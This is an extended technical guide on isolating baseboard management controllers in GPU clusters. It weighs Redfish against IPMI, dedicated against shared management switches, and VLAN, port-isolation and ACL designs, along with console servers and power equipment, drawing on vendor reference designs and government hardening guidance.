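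These advantages depend on turning IPMI off. If both protocols accept the same accounts, an attacker can collect the code through IPMI, work out the password and log in through Redfish. The encrypted connection also depends on keeping the certificate's private key secret, because the BMC uses that key to prove its identity. In his internet scan, Moore found 13,669 devices whose private key was available in published firmware. An attacker who has that key and can intercept the administrator's connection could pose as the BMC and receive the password.

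Redfish software has had serious flaws too. CVE-2024-54085, the AMI flaw that attackers have used, is in the Redfish interface, so switching from IPMI to Redfish would not have protected an operator from it. Eclypsium's list of earlier flaws in the same firmware includes one from 2022 that let an attacker run code through Redfish and another from 2023 in a Redfish extension. According to Eclypsium's *Lights Out Forever*, attackers could reach the 2023 flaws over the network or from a server's own compromised operating system.

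Redfish accounts with limited privileges may also be able to gain more. IBM's *Security Bulletin* describes CVE-2026-7868, a flaw in the web interface of its OpenBMC-based Power servers that let read-only users make themselves administrators. Operators often give read-only accounts to monitoring programs, assuming that a stolen monitoring password can't do much harm. IBM fixed the flaw in firmware FW1110.30.

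Moore found five more flaws in Redfish and related web software. In each case, the BMC inserted text from the caller into a system command or database query without proper checks. One flaw required an administrator's login, one required an operator's, and two worked with any valid login. The fifth required no login and gave the caller full control of the BMC's operating system.

Even so, Moore's first recommendation is to disable IPMI where the hardware allows it, because using Redfish alone avoids most of the attack surface. This is sound advice, since vendors can fix each of these Redfish flaws with an update, whereas CVE-2013-4786 will remain for as long as IPMI is on. But Redfish still needs network-level protection. Moore recommends restricting which addresses can reach it, and Help Net Security says it belongs on an isolated management network.

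Some operators will have to keep IPMI for older equipment, or for scripts that open text consoles. A random 20-character password makes guessing impractical, and an unusual username makes the code harder to obtain. An ACL that allows IPMI only from the few machines that need it also reduces exposure to the flaws that bypass the password.

### What the login flaws mean for the network

A BMC has to process messages before it can authenticate their senders, and much of the damage in these cases happens at that stage. The network should therefore refuse all traffic to a BMC except from the machines that manage it. Blocking only UDP port 623 stops IPMI but leaves the web interface and SSH open.

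Limiting who can connect to the controllers also limits what an outsider can learn about them. Moore found that many BMCs answer simple IPMI queries before login. On some Dell servers the reply contains the service tag, and on some Supermicro servers it identifies the board model. An attacker could use these details to choose which flaw to exploit.

Isolation matters most before a patch is available and installed, which can take a long time for BMCs. In comments to Expert Insights, Mark Stockley of the security company ThreatDown said that administrators are wary of BMC updates because a failed one could cut off remote access to a machine they can't easily visit. He also said the industry has no common way to update controllers from different vendors. In a GPU cluster, operators have to schedule these updates around jobs that may occupy every server for weeks.

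An isolated network still needs secure logins. Most of Moore's 123 flaws can be exploited only after logging in, so good passwords still block them. BeyondMachines warns operators not to rely on isolation alone for CVE-2024-54085. An intruder on a head node, for example, could still exploit flaws that isolation keeps everyone else from reaching.

An intruder can also use one controller to attack the others. If they all share one open network, a hijacked BMC can send requests to every other BMC on it, and that traffic doesn't pass through a firewall at the network's edge. Moore therefore recommends giving each device its own VLAN where the network allows it.

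## Should the management network have its own switches or share them with other traffic?

An operator can build the management network from its own switches and cables, or run it as a logical network on switches that also carry storage and user traffic. Separate switches give stronger protection, and in a GPU cluster they add less cost than an operator might expect. The racks need their own management switches in either design, because a BMC has a slow copper port and the switches that carry storage traffic have fast optical ports. The operator has to decide whether to connect those rack switches to dedicated switches or to the shared ones.

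Switches in a large network usually form layers, with leaf switches connecting to the equipment and spine switches connecting the leaf switches to each other. A physically separate management network has its own leaf and spine switches, which carry only management traffic. In the shared designs that NVIDIA and Cisco publish for GPU clusters, the management network has its own leaf switches but shares spine switches with other networks.

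### How separate switches keep traffic apart

Each BMC connects to a management leaf switch in its rack, which connects to the management spine. The jump host, the head nodes and any link out of the building also connect to this network. No cable joins it to the storage or in-band switches, so a packet from a server's ordinary network card can reach a BMC only through a machine connected to both networks, such as a head node, even if a storage switch is misconfigured.

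If a technician connects a management switch to an in-band switch by mistake, the two networks may become one. A BMC that uses its shared network port also bypasses the separation, because its traffic leaves through the server's ordinary network card. NSA's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) recommends strict ACLs on management interfaces even in a physically separate network, in case of a misconfiguration.

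Separate switches also don't help much if the operator plugs the wrong ports into them. Cisco (2026), in a design for cloud providers with NVIDIA's GB300 racks, gives the management network its own leaf and spine switches. But it also connects the compute trays' "host management ports", which belong to the servers' operating systems, to those switches. On such a network, only the switches' configuration stops a server's operating system from reaching the BMCs.

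When a management switch fails, jobs keep running, but the operator loses contact with every controller plugged into it. A second switch can't take over if each BMC has only one cable. Failures in backup links are easy to miss because nobody normally uses those links. Cisco's *Out of band best practices* (2025) recommends testing management ports regularly and switching over to the backup paths at least once a year.

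### How shared switches keep traffic apart

A shared network relies on numbers and tables in the switches to separate management traffic from other traffic. With a VLAN, the operator assigns each switch port a number. When a message arrives from a BMC, the switch adds the port's number to it before sending it over a link that other VLANs also use. The next switch delivers the message only to ports with the same number.

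Devices on different VLANs cannot reach each other unless a router connects the VLANs. Virtual routing and forwarding (VRF) gives one router or switch a separate routing table for each network. The switch looks up packets from the management network only in the management table. If that table has no route to the in-band network, the switch drops packets addressed to it.

In a large cluster, the links between leaf and spine switches are usually routed, and an ordinary VLAN can't cross them. VXLAN solves this by wrapping each Ethernet frame in an IP packet that carries a segment number. The leaf switch at the other end removes the wrapper and delivers the frame only within that segment. The switches use another protocol, EVPN, to share which addresses belong to each segment and which switch leads to each address. None of these techniques encrypts traffic, so someone who controls a spine switch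 can read any management traffic passing through it that the endpoints haven't encrypted.

On a switch that carries both management and other traffic, one wrong VLAN number can undo the separation between them. NVIDIA's *Networking Planning and Design*, which covers the GB200 and GB300, assigns VLANs 101 and 102 to the servers' in-band ports in the first group of racks and 111 and 112 to the management ports. Entering 111 instead of 101 would put a server's in-band port on the same network as the BMCs, with no firewall between them.

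The published plan appears to contain a typing error. It gives groups 10 and 11 the same in-band VLANs, 1001 and 1002, although the pattern in the rest of the list would give group 11 1101 and 1102. The plan also uses 1001 for the VLAN in the management network's routing table. This overlap may be harmless, because a VLAN number only has to be unique within one switch. But if an operator copied the plan onto a switch that needed both VLANs, the in-band and management networks would conflict.

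Routes can also cross between VRF routing tables because operators sometimes copy them on purpose, for example to let a monitoring server reach both networks. If they copy a whole block of addresses instead of the server's single address, they open the management network to everything in that block. Anyone who gains administrator access to a shared switch could make the same change deliberately.

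Sharing switches can also make outages harder to fix. The spine switches' own management ports connect to a management leaf switch. If that leaf switch can reach the administrators only through the spine, a bad configuration on the spine can cut administrators off from the ports they need to repair it. The operator would then have to send engineers to the site, as Facebook did in 2021. Cisco advises against ever routing management traffic through the devices being managed.

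### What official guidance recommends

NSA ranks a physically separate management network as the most secure design, but says the extra network devices, cabling and servers can make it expensive. It describes logical separation as cheaper but less secure, and tells operators to choose after assessing their own risks. The main weakness it identifies in logical separation is that devices on the ordinary network may capture management traffic, or a switch may accidentally send management traffic over the ordinary network.

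NSA recommends strong encryption to prevent most of this leakage. This is another reason to prefer Redfish to IPMI, because an attacker who captures an IPMI login can start guessing the password. NSA's list of protocols to allow on the management network includes HTTPS and SSH but not IPMI, so an operator who followed it exactly could not use IPMI. However, the sheet covers network equipment in general, and NSA may not have had BMCs in mind.

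NSA also warns against login and logging services that serve both networks, because an intruder can use them to cross over.

NSA and CISA's June 2023 information sheet on BMCs is less demanding. According to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*, the agencies recommend isolating BMC connections on a VLAN, limiting which machines can communicate with the BMCs, and restricting or blocking internet access. NSA calls this "virtual network separation" in its own summary.

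The agencies aligned the BMC sheet with a set of minimum practices for all organizations, including many that had done nothing, so the sheet doesn't show that NSA had changed its mind about which design is safer. When CISA announced the sheet, it warned that operators often overlook network segmentation. A VLAN is a large improvement for a company whose BMCs share a network with office computers, but that is a weak reason to stop at a VLAN in a cluster with hundreds of GPUs.

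The agencies were stricter in December 2024, after hackers linked to China had broken into major telecommunications companies. CISA's *Enhanced Visibility and Hardening Guidance for Communications Infrastructure*, which NSA, the FBI and agencies in three other countries also signed, calls for an out-of-band network that is "physically separate from the operational data flow network" and recommends VLANs as an additional layer of separation. The guidance is for communications companies, although the agencies say it may also apply to other organizations that run their own equipment. A cloud provider running a GPU cluster has a similar problem, since it also carries traffic for customers it doesn't control.

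The US military has a similar rule, partly for reliability. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Network Infrastructure Policy Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2024) prohibits production traffic on out-of-band networks.

### Where the traffic meets in published designs

NVIDIA's design for the GB200 seems at first to follow the stricter advice. NVIDIA lists four physical networks, including an out-of-band network separate from the Ethernet network for storage and in-band traffic. In another chapter, NVIDIA writes that devices on the out-of-band network "should be physically isolated from system users".

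A BMC's traffic has its own switch only within the rack, however. In each block of eight racks, the leaf switches for in-band server traffic, storage and management all connect to the same pair of spine switches. Management traffic crosses that pair in its own VXLAN segment, and NVIDIA describes this as "logical network separation". Clusters with several of these blocks join them through a third layer of shared switches, and traffic from a head node in one block to a BMC in another would probably cross that layer too.

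For the DGX B300, which has eight GPUs per server, NVIDIA explicitly puts the in-band and out-of-band networks on "a common physical network" and separates them with VXLAN and EVPN. The management network still has its own leaf switches, but its traffic joins the rest at the spine. The version with an Ethernet compute fabric does the same.

The GB200 and B300 designs therefore differ much more in their descriptions than in their wiring. The GB200 design is less isolated in one respect, because its spine also carries high-speed storage traffic, which has its own fabric in the B300 designs. The difference in wording doesn't seem to reflect a change of policy, since NVIDIA published one of the B300 documents on May 29 (NVIDIA, 2025) and the GB200 document 18 days later. In the newer DGX Rubin NVL8 design, NVIDIA lists the out-of-band network as one segment of the Ethernet fabric, alongside storage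 and in-band traffic.

Operators who adopt these designs should also check which routes the cluster announces to outside networks. NVIDIA's default is to announce routes for the out-of-band network to the customer's network, which gives the customer's routers a path to the BMCs. Administrators may need that path, but a firewall or ACL has to restrict who can use it.

Cisco publishes designs with shared and dedicated management spines for the same GB300 racks. In the design for businesses that run their own cluster, Cisco (2026) counts the out-of-band network as a separate fabric but connects its uplinks to the spine switches that carry storage and in-band traffic. In the design for cloud providers, the management network has its own spine, and tenants can't reach that network directly.

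| Design | Management leaf switches | Spine | Other traffic on that spine |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GB200 | Separate | Shared | Storage and in-band |
| NVIDIA B300 | Separate | Shared | In-band |
| Cisco GB300, enterprise | Separate | Shared | Storage and in-band |
| Cisco GB300, cloud | Separate | Separate | None |

The enterprise version conflicts with Cisco's own best-practice guide because the spine switches carry management traffic for the cluster they belong to. It partly compensates by calling for the switches' own management ports to be connected separately. An administrator could then still reach a broken spine switch, but not the BMCs behind it until the switch was repaired.

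### What separate switches cost for eight racks

NVIDIA's *SN2201 and SN2201_M 1G Management Switch Systems User Manual* describes the switch NVIDIA uses for this job. It has 48 copper ports at 1 Gb/s and four uplink ports at up to 100 Gb/s. The 216 BMCs in the compute and switch trays of eight GB200 racks could share five of these switches, but some cables would have to run between racks. One switch per rack is simpler and leaves 21 copper ports free on each switch.

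Those spare ports fill up quickly. The table also includes the other management ports in the rack and two uplinks per switch, in case one uplink fails.

| Ports in use | Per rack | In eight racks | 48-port switches | Uplinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMCs of compute and switch trays | 27 | 216 | 8 | 16 |
| The same, plus power shelves and one operating-system port per switch tray | 44 | 352 | 8 | 16 |
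| Every management port | 89 | 712 | 16 | 32 |

The operator needs these switches in both designs. Physical separation also requires switches to connect them and a route out of the building. Two more SN2201s could connect the switches in eight racks. They have too few fast ports for 32 uplinks, but each rack switch could instead use two of its copper ports, one to each connecting switch. A rack with two switches has seven ports spare when 89 are in use, and the uplinks would take four of them.

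A 1 Gb/s uplink is enough for everyday management. Sending a 5 GB installation image to all 18 servers in a rack would take at least 12 minutes over one link, which is acceptable for a job operators do rarely. An operator who reinstalls servers through their BMCs every day would want faster uplinks.

ChannelOnline's *NVIDIA Spectrum SN2201* gives a list price of $3,895, though one reseller's listing is only a rough guide. At that price, the 16 rack switches cost about $62,000 in either design, and the two joining switches add about $7,800. The extra pair would typically use about 200 watts, while one of the eight power shelves in a GB200 rack can deliver 33,000 watts.

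Above the rack switches, Cisco's cloud design uses five management switches for eight racks, where the enterprise design uses one. Two of the five are spine switches with 64 ports at 800 Gb/s, far more than the management traffic from eight racks could need. Cisco specifies the same two spine switches for clusters of up to 512 racks, so the buyer of a small cluster also pays for room to expand.

A separate management network adds proportionally fewer switches as the cluster gets larger. For 576 GPUs, Cisco's parts list has five management switches above the racks and 54 switches for the compute, storage and in-band networks, a ratio of about 9%. For 9,216 GPUs, it has 28 and 1,160, a ratio of 2.4%.

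A separate management network costs more than the price of its switches. Cisco's best-practice guide recommends two management routers at each site, with at least two links to other sites that follow different physical routes. The recurring cost of those links depends on the location and could easily exceed the price of the switches. Somebody also has to update, monitor and repair the second network. Cisco suggests keeping it simple and reusing retired production switches that still have support contracts. The contract matters because BMCs often lack security updates, and a management switch without updates would protect them poorly.

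### When is it reasonable to share?

The main arguments for sharing switches are cost and staffing. Engineers who already run a VXLAN network can add a management segment with the same tools, and the spine already has spare capacity and backup links. A small team that runs one network well may neglect a second. If nobody updates the separate switches or notices when an uplink fails, the management network may not work in an emergency.

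Separation is worth more when people outside the operator's control have administrator rights on the servers. A tenant with those rights can send any traffic into the shared network, so a flaw or mistake in a switch could give them a path to other tenants' BMCs. For a cloud provider that rents out whole servers, a few extra switches per eight racks are a small expense for protection against that risk. NVIDIA's guide for cloud providers also supports separation, listing the Secure Management Network as one of four "unique networks". Cisco's cloud design has a separate spine and meets NVIDIA's requirements for cloud partners, so operators can use one without giving up NVIDIA's approval.

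A shared spine is defensible for a single organization whose users run jobs without administrator rights, if the management network keeps its own leaf switches and routing table. The operator should turn IPMI off, so that encryption protects any traffic that leaks, and allow routes only to the few machines that manage the controllers. The spine switches also need a management path that doesn't run through the spine. This path requires only a few cables and a small switch, and without it the operator risks an outage like Facebook's.

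An operator can start with a shared spine and separate it later. Because the leaf switches are already dedicated to management, separating eight racks mainly means adding two switches, moving 16 or 32 uplinks and reconfiguring the leaf switches. It would be much harder if BMCs and servers' ordinary ports shared leaf switches, because the operator would have to move hundreds of cables.

Until then, the operator has to keep checking that the logical separation works. Someone will soon complain if a wrong VLAN number cuts off a server, but not if it gives a server access to the BMCs, because nothing stops working. A scheduled test that checks that an ordinary server cannot reach any management address would catch many of these mistakes. The operator should run it from every group of racks and after every network change, because an error on one leaf switch may affect only the servers connected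 to it.

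## Why is a single flat management VLAN dangerous, and how is it divided?

A management network is flat when all its controllers share one VLAN and can send traffic directly to one another. An intruder who takes over one BMC can attack all the others without crossing a firewall, however well the operator has separated the management network from the rest of the cluster. In a GPU cluster, most BMCs will be the same model with the same firmware, so an exploit that works on one will probably work on hundreds.

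A flat management network takes almost no work to build. Dell tells customers that one of its management switches can run on its factory settings, which put every port in VLAN 1. Server controllers, switches, storage systems and PDUs all plug into that switch.

### NVIDIA's BasePOD example

BasePOD is NVIDIA's reference design for smaller clusters of its DGX servers. NVIDIA's *Network Deployment* guide places all the BMCs in one subnet, a block of addresses whose members can reach each other without a router. The sample configuration puts all 48 copper ports of the management switch in VLAN 101. It routes that network through the two switches that carry in-band traffic, because the head nodes must control the BMCs.

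The GPU servers connect to the same two switches. A router normally forwards traffic between all the networks attached to it, and the guide's sample settings include no ACL that limits this route to the head nodes. An operator who copied those settings unchanged would probably let anyone with a login on a GPU server connect to any BMC. NVIDIA expects operators to adapt the sample, and the first change should be to add an ACL.

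The guide then tells installers to verify that they can reach every management interface. A flat network passes that test, so installers also need to check that GPU servers and other BMCs can't reach those interfaces.

### How many paths a flat network leaves open

In a flat network of 1,000 controllers, each controller can open a connection to the other 999. That makes 999,000 paths, counting each direction separately because either controller could attack the other. The NSA recommends that only dedicated management hosts reach the devices, with at least two hosts in case one fails. Two hosts need only 2,000 paths to manage all 1,000 controllers.

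The gap widens as a cluster grows. On a flat VLAN, the 9,088 controllers in NVIDIA's largest GB200 design would have about 82.6 million paths between them, compared with 18,176 if only two management hosts could reach them. But these totals exaggerate the benefit of partial measures, because an intruder needs only one path to each victim. It is more useful to count how many other controllers a hijacked controller can reach, which is 999 on a flat network of 1,000 and should be zero.

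Sharing a VLAN also makes devices easier to find and impersonate. Moore lists several discovery protocols through which management devices announce themselves to everything on the same segment. Devices broadcast queries to find out which device holds a given address, and they usually accept the reply without verifying it. A hijacked BMC could claim the router's address and receive traffic that other devices send to the administrators.

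CISA tells operators to confirm that their out-of-band network doesn't allow management connections between devices. As early as June 2014, JH, a contributor to the NANOG mailing list for network operators, warned that an attacker could use one compromised server to get into a shared IPMI network, and suggested port isolation as the remedy.

### Isolating the ports

Port isolation leaves all the controllers in one VLAN and subnet but stops the switch from passing traffic between them. The operator marks each controller's port as isolated and leaves the port to the router or head node unmarked. An isolated port can communicate only with unmarked ports, as *Implement Private VLAN Functionality with Linux Bridge and Libvirt* (2020) explains for the Linux version of the setting.

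This is the easiest way to divide a flat network because no controller needs a new address. It also restricts broadcasts, which are messages sent to every other device on the VLAN. According to Ruckus' *Private VLAN configuration*, broadcasts from an isolated port go only to the unrestricted ports and to links between switches. A hijacked BMC therefore can't use broadcasts to find or mislead its neighbours.

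A router can undo port isolation. Pluribus Networks' *About Port Isolation* notes that devices on isolated ports can still communicate through a layer 3 device, meaning a router or a firewall that routes. Pluribus presents this as a way to force traffic through a firewall, but if the router forwards everything it receives, two BMCs can still reach each other. The router needs an ACL that drops traffic whose source and destination are both in the management subnet.

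Isolation can also fail between switches. Pluribus's port isolation covers one switch or a clustered pair, but eight GB200 racks may have 16 management switches. If each switch isolates only its own ports, a message can leave one switch through an uplink that isn't marked as isolated, enter the next through a similar uplink, and reach an isolated port there. The operator can prevent this with a private VLAN that all the switches support, or by ending each VLAN at its own rack.

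Not every switch supports private VLANs. Extreme Networks' *Private VLANs* lists two product series that don't. NVIDIA's management switches run Linux-based software, but configuring isolation in Linux doesn't guarantee that the switch's forwarding chip enforces it. Connecting two laptops to isolated ports, first on the same switch and then on different ones, would show whether a given model blocks traffic between them.

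DPUs need a separate setting to isolate the BMC from the main processor. NVIDIA's *OOB Network 3-Port Switch Control* describes a small switch inside the BlueField card that connects both to one management port. The rack switch has only one cable to the card, so it can't separate them, but the DPU's BMC can stop the main processor from using the port.

### Giving each rack or type of device its own subnet

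An operator can instead split the controllers among several VLANs, each with its own subnet. If 1,000 controllers form 20 groups of 50, a hijacked one can directly reach 49 others instead of 999. Grouping by device type also stops a hijacked server controller from directly reaching the PDUs. Segmentation limits ordinary faults too, and Cisco recommends it so that an outage in one part of the management network doesn't spread to another.

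NVIDIA's address plan for the GB200 and GB300 combines both kinds of grouping, with every four GPU racks sharing a subnet. For smaller clusters, NVIDIA's *nsnetcfg appendix* shows blocks of 64 addresses for the control servers, 32 for power equipment and 256 for the GPU racks. This plan clearly improves on BasePOD, but its groups are still large. Four GB200 racks contain 252 controllers even without their power shelves, so a hijacked BMC would share its subnet with about 250 other controllers.

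NVIDIA's plan also puts all these subnets in one routing table, so the router can forward traffic between any two of them. Unless an ACL blocks that traffic, a BMC in the first rack can still connect to a BMC in the last. Splitting the VLAN without an ACL limits how far faults and broadcasts spread but adds little security.

The ACL's final rule also matters. HPE's *management network acl configuration*, written for its Cray supercomputers, describes an ACL that blocks traffic in both directions between the compute node network and the hardware management network, then permits everything else. If the operator later adds a network for a new group of users, that network can reach the controllers until someone adds a rule to block it. CISA recommends denying everything by default and logging what the rules reject, so that a forgotten rule blocks legitimate traffic rather than exposing the controllers.

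### Filtering at each switch port

An ACL on every controller's switch port can stop traffic between controllers even if the VLAN stays flat. It can also limit which services each management host may use, which port isolation can't do. Many BMCs have their own address filter, which is worth turning on, but an intruder who controls the BMC can turn it off. To remove the switch's ACL, the intruder would have to take over the switch too.

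The main drawback is upkeep. An operator who adds a third management host has to change the lists on all the rack switches, and a mistake can cut administrators off from a whole rack. CISA advises operators to store switch configurations centrally and push them out, which makes such changes manageable. Switch chips also have limited space for rules, so one short list that applies to every BMC port scales much better than separate rules for each controller.

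Most switch ACLs check each packet in isolation. To let a BMC answer the head node, the ACL has to permit packets from the BMC's web port to the head node, even if the head node didn't request them. A firewall that tracks connections can reject the unrequested packets. A large cluster may therefore need simple filters on the rack switches to keep controllers apart, and a firewall between the controllers and the management hosts.

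### One VLAN for each device

Moore recommends the finest division, a separate VLAN for each device. Each controller then shares its VLAN only with its router, so it has no neighbours to attack or impersonate. The router still needs an ACL between the VLANs, as it does with larger groups.

In a large cluster, this design runs out of VLAN numbers. They stop at 4094, and NVIDIA's *VLAN-aware Bridge Mode* shows that its switch software reserves some of those, including 4000 to 4064 by default for certain routed designs. A cluster with 9,088 controllers would need more than twice as many numbers as exist. The operator can avoid this by having each rack switch route its own traffic, so that every rack can reuse the same 48 numbers.

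Giving each controller its own subnet would use up the available addresses sooner. The smallest conventional subnet has four addresses, of which the router and the controller use two. The 568 controllers in eight GB200 racks would therefore need 2,272 addresses, but NVIDIA's example plan gives the entire management network 2,048. Subnets of two addresses would fit, if the BMCs accept them. The operator would also have to maintain 568 subnets, each with its own router address and entry in the address server.

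Some switches can separate devices without all these VLANs. Cisco's *Securing Data Centers with Microsegmentation using VXLAN GPO* (2025) describes a feature of its Nexus 9000 switches that assigns devices to security groups and applies rules between the groups. An operator could put all the BMCs in one group and the management hosts in another, wherever they are in the building. This design only works with switches that support the feature.

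For most GPU clusters, one subnet per rack with port isolation inside it is better than one VLAN per device. With an ACL at the router, it prevents the same attacks, and eight racks need eight subnets instead of 568. One VLAN per device makes more sense where the switches lack port isolation, or for a few devices that the operator trusts less than the rest.

### Which connections to allow

After blocking traffic between controllers, the operator has to decide what else they can reach. The table assumes the rules deny any traffic it doesn't list. "In" means a management host opens the connection to a controller, and "out" means the controller opens it. Here "controllers" includes the management ports of switches and power equipment. The port numbers are the usual ones, but individual products may differ.

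| Source | Destination | Protocol and port | Direction | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head nodes, jump host | BMCs | HTTPS, TCP 443 | In | Allow |
| Jump host | BMCs, switches, console servers | SSH, TCP 22 | In | Allow if administrators use it |
| Monitoring server | Controllers | SNMPv3, UDP 161 | In | Allow |
| Controllers | Monitoring server | SNMPv3 alerts, UDP 162 | Out | Allow |
| Controllers | Log server | Syslog over TLS, TCP 6514 | Out | Allow |
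| Controllers | Internal time server | NTP, UDP 123 | Out | Allow |
| Controllers | Address server or its relay | DHCP, UDP 67 and 68 | Both | Allow if addresses aren't static |
| Firmware update host | Controllers | HTTPS, TCP 443 | In | Allow during updates |
| Controllers | Internal image server | HTTPS, TCP 443 | Out | Allow only if the controller must fetch its own files |
| Any machine | BMCs | IPMI, UDP 623 | In | Deny |
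| Any controller | Any other controller | All | Both | Deny |
| Any controller | Internet | All | Out | Deny |

SNMP is a protocol for reading a device's status, such as temperatures and port errors. Version 3 adds encryption and user authentication, and both CISA and Cisco advise against the earlier versions. An operator who still needs IPMI can add a line for the hosts that use it. A central login service or name server would also need its own line.

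The first line of the table allows more access than it seems to, because port 443 on a DGX server's BMC carries the remote console and virtual boot media as well as the web pages, according to NVIDIA's *DGX OS Connectivity Requirements*. An ACL can therefore restrict who connects, but only the privileges of a program's account can allow it to read the temperature without also letting it restart the server.

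The ACL's list of sources has to include standby machines. In NVIDIA's Mission Control software, the active head node holds a shared address that passes to the other head node if the active one fails, and a group of administrative servers holds further shared addresses. A server may still open connections from its own address. If the ACL lists only the shared address or only the first head node, the operator could lose power control of the whole cluster during a failover.

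Blocking internet access is easier if the controllers have no route to the internet. Cisco recommends leaving out the default route, which tells a device where to send traffic for unknown addresses. It also recommends putting log servers and other supporting services inside the management network, or at least making them reachable within it. A BMC then can't check the vendor's website for updates, so the operator has to download and verify the files elsewhere and copy them to an internal server.

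### Tools that stop working

Inventory programs are often the first to break. Discovery protocols such as SSDP and mDNS send messages to the whole local segment, and routers don't normally forward them, so a program on a head node in another subnet will find nothing. It can still contact each controller directly if it has a list of addresses.

That list can come from the factory. NVIDIA tells operators to obtain an inventory file for each rack, which records the hardware address of every network port on the compute trays, NVLink switches and power shelves. Without the file, someone has to collect the addresses port by port. Cisco suggests port security, a setting that makes a switch port accept only known hardware addresses. The operator can set it up by combining the inventory file with the cabling plan, which records the switch port for each device. Port security stops a technician's laptop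 from joining the network by accident, but an intruder can copy a permitted address.

Vendors disagree on how to assign addresses. Cisco says every interface on the management network must have a static address. NVIDIA uses DHCP, which assigns addresses automatically, and its example network sets aside a pool of 105 of them. Static addresses keep working if the DHCP server fails, but typing hundreds of them is error-prone. A good compromise is to have the DHCP server always give each known controller the same address, with long leases and no pool for unknown devices once installation is finished.

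DHCP requests are broadcasts, so they don't cross from one subnet to another. A relay on the router has to forward them to the server. NVIDIA's GB200 deployment guide includes a relay on the border switches. If the operator creates a new subnet and forgets the relay, its controllers will keep their addresses until the leases expire and then become unreachable, possibly days after the change.

Some devices do need to reach each other. The BasePOD guide sets up two InfiniBand switches as a pair with a shared management address, so that one can take over managing the fabric from the other. Isolating their management ports would probably break this arrangement. A private VLAN can include a community group, whose members can reach each other and the unrestricted ports but not the isolated ones. Such groups should be small and exclude BMCs.

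The first management switch needs its own setup because the software that configures the others has to reach them through it. NVIDIA's *Configure Cluster Ethernet Networking* lists separate requirements for this switch, and the appendix gives it a temporary address used only for provisioning. Temporary settings like this tend to be open, and nothing breaks if they are left in place, so the operator should put their removal on the installation checklist.

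### Moving a live network in stages

An operator can divide a flat management network without stopping jobs, because jobs don't depend on the servers' BMC connections. Engineers could lose contact with the BMCs partway through, so before starting they should have a saved configuration to return to and a way to reach the switches that doesn't depend on the management VLAN.

Dividing the VLAN begins with recording which systems communicate with the controllers. CISA recommends monitoring traffic flows and establishing a baseline of normal behavior, with collection points at the network's main entrances and exits. On a flat VLAN, traffic between two controllers never reaches those points, so the rack switches have to report it. A few weeks of records will show daily monitoring but may miss a firmware update or a head-node failover, so it helps to carry out one of each while recording.

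The router is the best place to start, because an ACL there can block GPU servers and office computers from reaching the BMCs while still allowing the management hosts, with no new settings on any controller. The operator can first log the traffic that the new rules would reject, investigate each source, and then enforce the rules. In a network like the BasePOD sample, this removes an ordinary user's easiest route to the BMCs. The operator can remove IPMI and internet access next, after another period of logging.

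The operator should then enable port isolation one rack at a time, starting with a rack that has no important jobs in case a BMC becomes unreachable when a server crashes. After each rack, engineers should check that the head nodes can still read every BMC, open a console, attach boot media and restart a spare server. They should also plug a test machine into a BMC port and confirm that it can't reach any other BMC, in the same rack or elsewhere.

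Separate subnets can wait until last, because they require new addresses. If an operator changes a BMC's address before moving its switch port, or the reverse, the BMC is unreachable until both match. DHCP makes the change easier. The operator shortens the leases a few days ahead, prepares the new addresses and the relay, and then moves the rack's ports together. Every ACL, monitoring program and head-node record that contains an old address has to change at the same time.

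NVIDIA suggests simulating switch configurations in its Air service, which can catch wrong VLAN numbers and missing routes before anyone touches the real switches. The simulation is less likely to reveal how a particular BMC responds to a new address or whether a switch's chip enforces isolation. Testing one rack of real equipment through a full firmware update and a head-node failover is a better way to predict what will happen in the other racks.

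## How should switch consoles and power equipment be connected?

Most switches should connect to the management network through their Ethernet management ports, with a console server as a second means of access. Power equipment should have its own subnet that no BMC can reach, because a PDU can cut power to everything in its rack, including the equipment an engineer would use to respond.

### The two ways into a switch

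A switch's Ethernet management port has its own network address. Administrators log in to it over SSH or a web interface, monitoring programs read temperatures and error counts from it, and configuration software uses these ports to update many switches at once. The port works only if the switch has started properly and its network settings are correct.

The switch's serial console port has no network address and simply carries text to and from whatever is at the other end of the cable. An engineer can use it to watch the switch start, interrupt a failed start, or repair the settings that the Ethernet port depends on. In a Black Hat conference talk, LaSpina (2026) lists configuring routers and firewalls among the tasks for which serial connections are still used.

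| | Ethernet management port | Serial console port |
|---|---|---|
| Needs working network settings | Yes | No |
| Shows the earliest start-up messages | No | Yes |
| Typical speed | 1 Gb/s | 115,200 bits per second |
| Time to copy a 1 GB software image | About 8 seconds | About a day |
| Can send data to | Any address the network allows | The device at the other end of the cable |

Cisco recommends reaching a switch in-band first, then through its management port, then through its console. The NSA tells operators to accept management logins only from the management network, which rules out Cisco's first choice. The NSA's rule suits a GPU cluster better because tenants also use the in-band network.

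NVLink switch trays have separate Ethernet ports for the switch's operating system and its BMC. NVIDIA says some cloud providers require this separation. But a USB link inside the tray carries Ethernet traffic between the two, so separate cables don't isolate them completely.

A switch's console port can give more control than its Ethernet port. On many switches, someone at the console can interrupt start-up and reset the administrator's password, because the designers assumed that this person was standing in front of the switch. The reset requires a restart, which a PDU can cause by cycling the power. An intruder who controls both the console server and the PDU therefore has much the same access to the switch as someone in the room, so the two devices should not accept the same login.

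### What a console server does

A console server has a serial port for each device it serves and one or two Ethernet ports. An administrator logs in over SSH and chooses a device. The console server then sends the administrator's keystrokes over that device's serial cable and returns the device's output. Many models can also record the session.

Two 48-port console servers would cover all 71 Ethernet switches in eight racks of NVIDIA's GB300 design and leave 25 ports for firewalls and storage systems.

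NSA recommends using only serial connections or console servers to manage critical devices, such as the firewalls and routers at the edge of a network. On an Ethernet management network, a hijacked router can send packets to any device the network lets it reach. A serial connection creates what NSA calls a "protocol break", because the router can only send text to the console server, which doesn't pass that text to its other ports.

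This protection disappears if someone also plugs the router's Ethernet management port into the shared management network. But monitoring and configuration programs can't easily use serial connections. Relying on serial alone is also impractical for most of a GPU cluster's switches, since NVIDIA's software for managing the InfiniBand and NVLink fabrics needs the Ethernet connection. A reasonable compromise is to use serial alone for the firewall that protects the management network and for the routers at the cluster's edge. The other switches can use Ethernet with port isolation, with serial as a backup.

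The console server also needs a path that doesn't depend on the switches it is used to repair. If its only link runs through one management switch, a mistake on that switch cuts off the console needed to fix it. Cisco recommends a dedicated console server at each site, linked to both management routers and powered by two supplies on separate circuits. Some operators add a cellular link.

### One device that reaches every switch

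An intruder who takes over a console server can try to log in to every switch connected to it. If an administrator disconnected without logging out of a switch, the session may still be running, and the next person to open that port won't need a password.

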